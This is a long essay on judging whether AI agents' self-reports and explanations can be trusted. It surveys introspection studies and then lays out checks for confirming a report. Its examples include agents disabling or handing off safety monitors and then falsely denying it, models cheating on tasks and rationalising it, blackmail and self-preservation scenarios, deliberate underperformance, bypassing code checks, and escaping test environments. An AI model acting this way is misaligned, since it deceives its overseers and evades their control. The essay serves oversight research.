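A model might also know its tendencies without inferring them from any episode. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking models to predict features of their own answers. For example, a model that would continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo" should predict that the second letter of its answer would be "o". The models had to make these predictions without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers checked each one by giving the model the real question in a separate conversation.

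Untrained models did about as well at predicting their own behaviour as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new sets of questions from 32.6% to 49.4%. Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on the behaviour of another model, Llama 70B, using as many examples as Llama had received. Llama's predictions of its own behaviour were still 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's predictions of it. When further training changed how a model behaved, its predictions followed the new behaviour.

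This is good evidence that the trained models used something beyond a record of their past answers. They may have started working out the answer internally and identified the feature they needed, which would explain why they failed on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story. That would also limit what the research group can learn from such predictions. A model can work out its reply to a short question when it has the whole question, but when asked whether it would attack a real company, it has only a one-line description of a situation that developed over 1,200 actions by the internal model.

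Models can sometimes describe habits they learned in training without being taught to describe them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports the best-known example, from Betley and colleagues (2025). They trained a model on examples of insecure code, and it could then state, "The code I write is insecure."

This ability may require only a small change to a model. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) describes producing it with a rank-1 adapter, which is about the smallest addition one can make to a model's adjustable numbers. Adding a single fixed pattern to the model's internal values recovered the full effect on behaviour. As with the models trained on Macbeth's choices, the same change may cause both the behaviour and the model's description of it, without the description depending on the behaviour.

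Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, studied a broader tendency, the general toxicity that can result from training a model on wrong answers to trivia questions. They induced it in GPT-4.1 models and then reversed it with further training. The models rated themselves as significantly more harmful while they were misaligned than before the training or after its reversal. These ratings matched a real change in the models, but a model that has learned to give wrong answers might also call itself harmful because that was the wrong answer before the training. To rule this out, researchers would have to check whether such models describe their harmless traits correctly.

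### Training models to describe themselves

Because untrained self-descriptions are unreliable, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to train models to describe themselves accurately. They gave each of several hundred copies of a model a known habit, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained one small add-on that, when attached to any of these copies, makes it describe its habit. They also attached the add-on to models with habits not included in its training.

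One test used 56 models that other researchers had given hidden habits and then trained not to disclose them. An AI investigator with the add-on identified the habit in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best method. But the investigator could make ten guesses per model and succeeded if any was right, so someone who had to act on a single guess would be right less often.

In another test, a model reported 16 of its 52 trained behaviours with the add-on and two without it. It never named the goal that connected them, which was to get high scores from the program that rated its answers. The add-on also works better on recently added habits than on older ones. The model reported a habit in 8 to 10% of answers when the habit was present before the researchers trained the add-on, and in 22 to 26% when they added the same habit afterwards.

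The add-on often produces reports of habits that a model doesn't have. Of the answers from two models that deliberately underperformed, 33.0% mentioned such behaviour, but so did 15.8% of answers from comparable models that didn't underperform. One such answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2, which would raise the probability that a model is deliberately underperforming from 10% to about 19%. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge the high rate of false reports and don't claim that the models are introspecting in any strict sense.

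Another possible weakness of training on self-descriptions is that they describe the model's earlier behaviour, which the training itself may change. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, recorded whether removing a hint changed a small model's answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained the model to say what removing the hint would do. They also penalised it for drifting from its original answers. Some answers changed anyway, so some of the descriptions it had learned were out of date.

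When a model's old and new behaviour differed, its explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time, even though all its training examples described the old behaviour. The figure was 82% for moral judgements of people's stories and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. The explanations fitted the old behaviour better without the penalty for drifting. When the penalty was applied, they also followed changes that Guo and colleagues caused by training the model on other material.

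These models seem to have learned to produce their explanations with some of the same machinery that produces their behaviour. A model that had only memorised a description of itself would have kept repeating it. When the researchers altered internal values at different points in the model, the effects on its answers and on its explanations correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty.

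Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, show that a model can have a tendency well before it can describe it. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model only on the choices of invented characters such as Macbeth, never on reports about them.

| Stage of training | Correlation of choices with the intended preferences | Correlation of self-reports with choices |
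| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier stage, the model's choices already followed its preferences closely, but asking it about those preferences would have revealed almost nothing. Smaller models of the same family also learned to choose well but never became good at reporting their preferences. Two of them ended up with reports that tended to get the direction of their preferences wrong.

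The researchers also found a difference inside the models. They trained 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only one reported faithfully, and estimated how much each component of a model contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contribution were more alike in the faithful models (an average similarity of 0.34) than in the unfaithful ones (0.08). This difference could eventually help to identify trustworthy reports without checking their content, but so far Atkinson and colleagues have shown it only for simple preferences that they had instilled in the models.

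### How well self-descriptions predict conduct

When researchers instead ask ordinary models about their general character, the answers predict behavior poorly. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models standard personality questionnaires and then tasks that psychologists use on people. In one task, the model chose how many cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties. Another tested whether the model would change its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

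Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had no detectable effect on how often it gave in to the user.

The comparison behind the 52% is demanding because it assumes that traits relate to conduct in a model as they do in a person, and a model's answers might predict its conduct in some other way. If traits and conduct were unrelated, we would expect only about 5% of the links to be significant, so the 24% may reflect some real connection. The largest Qwen model also matched the human pattern 82% of the time, the only result clearly above chance. But a reader will interpret a model's "I am conscientious" as she would a person's, and for most of the models that would mislead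 her about as often as it helped.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, avoided this problem by asking models to predict their own rates of specific behaviours, such as giving in to pushback or misusing a tool. Across nine tests, the predictions correlated at 0.04 with what the models did. Showing a model the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but the correlation was 0.28 when the model saw the items and was asked about "capable AI agents in general". Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did.

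The models clearly failed the outside-observer test. They seem to have had a rough theory of how AI assistants behave and applied it to themselves, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. The most advanced models showed no detectable advantage specific to themselves.

These results don't refute the more favourable ones. Binder and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Shenoy and colleagues all trained their models to report, while models that could describe themselves without such training usually had a narrow habit that someone had recently added. Blandfort and Pawar also tried training models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at some narrow predictions, but the improvement didn't spread widely, and the training changed the behaviour they were predicting. For now, an ordinary model's statement "I always check before I delete anything" should barely change the research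 group's estimate of how often it checks.

### Measuring tendencies without asking

Researchers can also place a model in many situations and count what it does. Anthropic did this after the incidents, using an AI auditor to simulate new situations in which the models could cause harm.

| Simulated situation and behaviour | Sonnet 4.6 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking exercise with no permitted solution: did something severely harmful | 27% | 82% | 33% |
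| Other technical work: tried to break out of its test environment | 70% | 59% | 0% |
| Simplified version of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face: carried it out | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 82% comes from 150 runs, which gives a range of roughly 75% to 87%. This is much narrower than the range from one episode, but it applies only to this exercise. Mythos 5 was much more dangerous than Sonnet 4.6 in the first situation and slightly less so in the second, so a single score for recklessness would hide this difference. The auditor was trying to provoke harmful behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Whenever a model concluded that its surroundings were simulated, it was right.

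Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, a study led by AISI researchers, put less weight on absolute rates and measured what makes them rise or fall. They built 11 situations in which a model could do something its users wouldn't want. In one, an assistant selects messages for a chief executive to see, and one message recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers randomly varied 12 features of each situation, such as whether the model faces replacement or has instructions to pursue a goal, and collected over 600,000 responses from 23 models. They then fitted an equation of this form:

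odds of unwanted behaviour = e^(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b is the starting level for a given model and situation, and each c is the effect of one feature. Odds put rare and common behaviour on the same scale, since going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 33% to 50%.

Changes in how often a behaviour occurs can separate explanations that a single rate can't. If a model hides a message about its own replacement, it may be protecting itself, or it may just be easy to push into odd behaviour. If it is protecting itself, removing the threat should change its behaviour. A stated goal, or a conflict between the model's goals and people's, increased unwanted behaviour in 92% of the cases where the feature had a clear effect. Whether the behaviour would achieve anything mattered little, which is some evidence that the models weren't mainly pursuing results, though Järviniemi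 and colleagues warn that they had made this feature less obvious than the others.

The researchers also faced a version of the search problem. The models hardly ever misbehaved at first, so the researchers adjusted the situations until they did. Stopping at that point selects an unusually bad result, so removing a threat from the situation will usually be followed by less misbehaviour even if the threat made no difference. To reduce this error, the researchers tested each adjustment on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. The finished situations still aren't typical of ordinary use, and some models wrote that they suspected a test.

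Accurately measuring how often a model does something can also leave its motive unclear. When an assistant had to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, the newest Claude models in the study almost always sent it unless the situation included a conflict of goals. The transcripts showed that the models had often stopped to ask the user for clarification, even though the results looked like a strong tendency to put their own goals first.

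## How can a particular report be confirmed or undermined?

An investigator checking whether a report is true should first write down what else could explain the act. The blog post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which an AI system's behaviour looked sinister but had a more innocent explanation. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite instructions not to. They stopped once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths. The cases show that an innocent explanation is easy to miss, though not how often it is the right one, because they were hand-picked.

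The agent that deleted the measurements said it had thought the file was a leftover copy. The main rival explanation is that it was following a standing instruction to delete every file with "old" in its name. The table lists eight checks that could help the research group decide which explanation is right, roughly in order of increasing effort.

| Check | Supports the report | Counts against it | Possible for |
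| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could the speaker have known? | She had access to what she reports | She couldn't have had access | Both |
| Does a contemporaneous record agree? | It contains the reported reason | It contains a different reason | Both |
| Does the answer survive other wordings and separate questioning? | The answer stays the same | The answer follows the question | Both, but only models can answer afresh each time |
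| Does it beat an outsider's guess? | The speaker is right where outsiders are wrong | Outsiders do as well, so the report adds nothing | Both |
| Does it contain details the questioner didn't supply? | The details later prove true | They prove false | Mainly people |
| Does removing the reason change the behaviour? | The act becomes rarer | The act is as common as before | Models only |
| Do internal readings agree? | They show the reported state, but not in comparison cases | They show a conflicting state | Models only |
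| Does it yield a new prediction? | The prediction comes true | The prediction fails | Both |

### Access and records

The first check is whether the person or agent could have had the information that the report relies on. If an agent says it compared the contents of two files, but the log has no command that opened either of them, the report is false. A driver's report that she saw a cyclist is also false if a parked van was between them. Passing this check is only weak support, because someone who makes up a reason will usually make up one that she could have had.

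The same check matters when an investigator suspects a lie. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had falsely told a user that it hadn't removed a safety monitor. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, another agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor. Astra handed the job to a subagent (an agent working under it) with looser instructions, and both then took those instructions as permission to drop the monitor.

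The changed code shows that the denial was false. Before calling it a lie, an investigator would need to know what was in Astra's context when the user asked. Astra had reasoned about dropping the monitor, so it probably had what it needed to answer correctly. But if a summary had since replaced that reasoning, the denial could have been a wrong guess.

The second check is to compare the report with a record from the time, and the investigator should read all of the record. In the same document, OpenAI disclosed another incident, in which a researcher told an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol not to post anything in Slack, the company's chat app. The agent first decided that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts, and its subagent agreed, but the agent then changed its mind and had the alerts suppressed. If it later explained that it was only following the rule, the end of its reasoning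 would support the explanation, but the earlier part would show that it had already found a more sensible reading and abandoned it.

A chain of thought can also contain information that a human reader would miss. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes testing for this by rewording the chain of thought without changing its meaning. If the model can no longer complete its reasoning, it was probably relying on something in the exact wording, and an investigator shouldn't assume the text means what it appears to mean. Passing the test doesn't show that the text includes all of the model's reasoning.

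### Asking again

The third check is for the research group to ask about the deletion in several ways. It could ask "What led to the deletion?", "You knew it wasn't a copy, didn't you?" and "You were sure it was a copy, weren't you?", and request a private note that the operators won't read. If the agent mentions a copy each time, the wording didn't produce the answer. If it agrees with both leading questions, its agreement isn't evidence of what it believed.

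Even a neutral question can affect the answer. In its investigation of the security incidents, Anthropic found that models often answered "What's going on?" differently from "Are you connected to the real internet?" The specific question may remind the model of something it had ignored, so its answer to the general question is usually a better guide to what it had been considering. But the model may also leave out something it did consider when it answers a general question.

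The group can put each question to a separate copy of the agent, starting from the same transcript, so that no answer affects another. The officer can't do this with the driver, so he should ask his open question first. Once he has suggested an answer, he can't take it back. If there were passengers, he should question them separately before they have compared stories. The passengers can't confirm what she thought, but they may remember what she said or whether she slowed down.

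An answer can pass all these tests and still be false. A liar can stick to a story, and a model can give the same false explanation for every deletion.

In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz varied who the question seemed to be about. The model Kimi K2 Thinking had solved a task by reading a secret number that it was supposed to work out. Asked whether its solution was legitimate, it said yes in 16 of 20 answers. When the researchers gave it the record of the run as a case to assess and asked the same question, it never said yes. In another version, they told it that they had no logs and would disqualify models that had cheated. It then claimed in 4 of 20 answers to have found the number by a proper search.

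The model could evidently recognise the cheating, so its "yes" wasn't due to a lack of understanding. Singh and Kroiz suggest it had rationalised what it did, but also point out that its later judgement doesn't show it meant to deceive anyone when it acted.

The fourth check compares the agent's explanation with those of outsiders who have the same facts. The group could give the transcript, without the agent's explanation, to an engineer and to a different model, and ask each why the agent deleted the file. If both say that the file probably looked like a copy, the agent's answer may still be true, but the group learns little from it that they couldn't have worked out from the transcript. If the outsiders saw less than the agent did, the agent might give a better explanation only because it had read more, which would look like privileged access.

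One case can't show that a speaker generally explains its own actions more accurately than outsiders do. To test that, the group would need to compare the agent's explanations with the outsiders' guesses across a set of similar deletions with known causes.

The fifth check is whether the report contains information that nobody gave the speaker. Suppose the driver says that the cyclist was looking at his phone, and film from a shop's camera, which nobody had watched when she said it, later shows that he was. This is good evidence that she was looking at him. It is much weaker evidence that she expected him to stop, because it confirms what she saw, not what she concluded from it.

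True details can mislead if the questioner let them slip, as happened in the false confessions Garrett studied. They can also be lucky guesses, so if the driver offers ten details and two prove true, the officer should also consider the eight that did not.

This check is less useful for models, because the operator can usually read everything in the agent's context. It works if the chain of thought is still in that context and the questioner hasn't seen it. The agent might say it had noticed that both files had 744 rows, and the group could then look for that remark in the stored reasoning. A match would show that the agent had access to its earlier reasoning, but the group could have learned the same thing by reading that reasoning.

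### Changing the case and running it again

For models, the sixth check is usually the best test of a causal claim. The group restores the folder to its original state, edits the older file so that it clearly isn't a copy, and runs the agent many times from a point before it first considered the file. If the agent deletes the file much less often than in unaltered runs, its belief that the file was a copy probably influenced its decision. The group should also try an irrelevant edit of the same size, in case any unfamiliar text makes the agent more careful.

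Rerunning a model from the point where it made a decision is possible only if someone has kept the right records. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends saving at least the full message history and a snapshot of the file system. Nobody can put a driver back at a junction with her memory erased, so the nearest equivalent for people is an experiment with other drivers.

If researchers remove a reason from a model's chain of thought, the model may write it again a few lines later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore removed it repeatedly until it stopped reappearing. They studied four models in an invented scenario where a model can blackmail someone by threatening to expose his affair. The models often wrote about their own survival, for example that it mattered more than ethics, which made self-preservation look like the motive. These statements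 disappeared after about one to four removals, and the models' choices then hardly changed. Removing sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival look more like rationalisations than causes. The result is strong evidence about the written sentences but weaker evidence about the motive, because the description of the situation was still in the context and could have influenced the models even if they didn't write about it.

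The researchers also found that models often disregard sentences written for them. In the blackmail scenario, a sentence the researchers wrote had no visible effect on the next few lines of reasoning in about 25% of cases. That fell to 11% when they had the model generate many continuations and picked one with the meaning they wanted. If a researcher's edit makes no difference, the model may have disregarded it.

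The timing of the removal also matters. Macar and colleagues gave a model questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and picked out reasoning that never mentioned the hint. They then deleted the hint, kept part of the reasoning, and had the model finish from there. Usually, the more of the reasoning they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. Deleting the hint at that stage was too late because it had already influenced many small steps. The research group would have the same problem if it deleted the instruction about "old" files only after the agent had begun to reason about which files to remove.

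Reports are also difficult to check because an act may have several causes. In another experiment by Singh and Kroiz, the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money, and came across a document showing that the company's main client used its product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model added its concerns to the email in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered this to 35%, and removing several possible reasons together lowered it to about 3%.

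Some causes hid the effects of others. With several reasons already removed, changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only from 18% to 13%. But when the researchers also removed a remark that the company's investor materials didn't identify the client, the same change lowered it from 19% to 3%. If removing one reason makes no difference, another may be producing the same result. The ethical content had the largest effect of any single reason, although it wasn't the reason the model gave most often.

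### Internal readings

The seventh check uses tools that translate a model's internal values into words. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether such tools help identify the causes of a model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript in which another model had done something unexpected, and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. They had already tested each change, so they knew the answer. In some trials, Opus could use one of three tools to read the other model's internal values.

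None of the tools improved its predictions. They often detected both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but these were usually already visible in the transcript. The tools almost never showed whether the feature had caused the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive. Most of the behaviours they studied were simple, such as coding mistakes, and they think the tools might do better on more sophisticated ones.

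In the deletion case, an internal reading such as "this file is a duplicate" would support the claim that the agent represented the file as a copy, but would do little to show that it removed the file for that reason. The group would also need to know how often the tool produces such a reading when the agent has no reason to think a file is a copy.

Anthropic made this kind of comparison with its internal research model. Its tool found signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack a real target but carried on anyway. It found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these answers it checked, so the result is only weakly reassuring. If there were only about 15, a rate of 10 in 210 would produce less than one case on average, and finding none would mean very little.

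### New predictions

Finally, the investigator can use the report to predict something that nobody has yet observed, and check whether the prediction is correct. The best predictions concern cases where the rival explanations imply different results, and the investigator should write each prediction down before seeing the result.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes such a test of Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had to add an automatic code check to a software library, but the check found many existing errors and blocked its work. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, often remarking that fixing them would be a lot of work. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if effort was the real reason. If it had instead thought that it wasn't supposed to fix the errors, it should sometimes have said so when asked about the case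 as an outsider, but it never did.

The researchers also tested whether the model realised that the user would disapprove. If it did, they expected it to hide the workaround by choosing a narrower review of its code, but it didn't. They don't treat this as proof that the model was unaware. It may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up. The more easily a prediction could fail even if the claim were true, the less its failure counts against the claim.

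Investigators can ask for a report in a form that is easier to test. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) judges a model's written reasoning by whether a second model can use it to predict the first model's answers to altered questions. Telling the first model about this test improved the predictions more than telling it not to leave out anything important. So the research group might ask its agent for an explanation that would let a colleague predict which files the agent would delete next.

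Even if a self-report correctly predicts behavior, that doesn't show how the speaker arrived at it. *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful* reports correlations of 0.79 to 0.90 between measures such as self-rated and actual harmfulness in GPT-4.1 models that researchers made misaligned and then trained back toward alignment, but it doesn't claim that the models introspected. How a model arrived at its self-report may not matter for predicting what it will do.

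OpenAI plans to use several of these checks on the agents that weakened its monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company is trying to determine whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI will build paired tests, rerun agents from the same point, and examine their internal activations.

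One useful test would compare two versions of a coding job that differ only in whether the agent is hindered by a monitor that watches for misbehaviour or by a harmless program that records error messages. An overzealous agent should switch off both about equally often, while one that evades monitoring should switch off the monitor more. The designers would have to make the two equally inconvenient, because an agent might also treat them differently if the monitor were more trouble to keep running.

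### Combining the results

Suppose the research group first gave a 10% chance that the agent deleted the file because it thought the file was a copy. The agent's report then doubled the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18%. The group runs the sixth and eighth checks and uses the likelihood-ratio rule to update the odds after each result. All the numbers are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | New odds | New probability |
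| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's report | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| The agent deletes the file less often when it plainly isn't a copy | 0.7 | 0.2 | 7 to 9 | 44% |
| As predicted, the agent deletes a duplicate with an ordinary name | 0.8 | 0.3 | 56 to 27 | 67% |

The first test can fail even if the claim is true, because the agent may overlook the change. It can also succeed if the claim is false, for instance if the change makes the file look important. If the agent had deleted the file as often as before, the claim's probability would have fallen from 18% to 8%. If the rerun had succeeded but the prediction had failed, the probability would have returned to 18%.

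The result depends heavily on the group's estimates. If a false claim has a 0.4 probability of passing the rerun test, rather than 0.2, the final figure is 51%.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one is calculated given the earlier evidence. If the agent becomes cautious whenever someone has edited its folder, that caution might affect both tests. The probabilities for the second test must then be conditional on the result of the first.

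The same mistake is easiest to make when people repeat a question. Suppose the group asks ten copies of the agent why it deleted the file, and all ten say they thought it was a duplicate. If each answer doubled the odds that this explanation is true, they would rise from 1:9 to 1,024:9, a probability of over 99%. But all ten copies have the same training and are reading the same transcript, so once one gives this answer, the others probably will too, whether or not it is true.

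Suppose that after the first answer, each further copy agrees with it 95% of the time if the claim is true and 90% of the time if it is false. Nine further answers that all agree then have a combined likelihood ratio of (0.95 ÷ 0.90)⁹, or about 1.6, which raises the probability that the claim is true from 18% to only 27%. Anthropic similarly notes that, for its own questions, more answers from the same points in a transcript would add little precision because they are so highly correlated. Repetition does show how often the agent gives a particular answer in that context.

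It is better to combine methods that are likely to go wrong in different ways. Singh and Kroiz call agreement between such methods the closest substitute for knowing the truth, and *Model Incrimination*, a paper on the same kind of investigation, uses it as its standard of evidence. But the methods may be less independent than they look. If the same AI system classifies the results of every experiment, one bias in that system could make all the methods agree.

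### How much confirmation is enough

The answer depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let F be the harm done by acting on a false claim, and M the harm done by ignoring a true one. If p is the probability that the claim is true, acting has the lower expected cost when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

Following up a lead may take an afternoon, but if the group ignores a real problem, it could lose another month's measurements. If losing the measurements would be 19 times as bad as losing the afternoon, a lead is worth following up when the probability of a real problem is above 5%. The agent's report was therefore worth following up before anyone had confirmed any of it.

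Publishing requires a higher probability, because other people will rely on the result and may not repeat the investigation. If publishing a false finding would be four times as bad as holding back a true one, the threshold is 80%. At 67%, the group could still publish the copy explanation as the more likely one if it also reports the rival explanation, the failed checks and its uncertainty. It shouldn't state as fact that the agent deleted the file because the agent thought it was a copy. One more independent check with a likelihood ratio of about 2 would raise the probability to about 80%. For a causal finding, at least one of the checks should be an experiment that doesn't rely on the speaker's words.

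A report needs the most confirmation when it is used to justify a sanction. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts generally don't turn the criminal standard into a number, but the jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Even a probability that high wouldn't justify punishing an employee if it were calculated from invented estimates. She should also be able to see the evidence and answer it, and some of it should be independent of her own statements.

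Restricting an agent's access needn't be a punishment. The deletion is enough reason to make the agent ask before it deletes anything else, whatever its motive. The group needs much more confirmation before it relies on the agent's harmless explanation to justify doing nothing further. A simple block on deletions would probably stop a confused agent, but an agent deliberately working against its users might find a way round it.

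OpenAI updated the system that reviews its coding agents' actions so that it blocks attempts to disable monitoring, although it admitted that it still had no satisfying explanation for why the two agents had done so.
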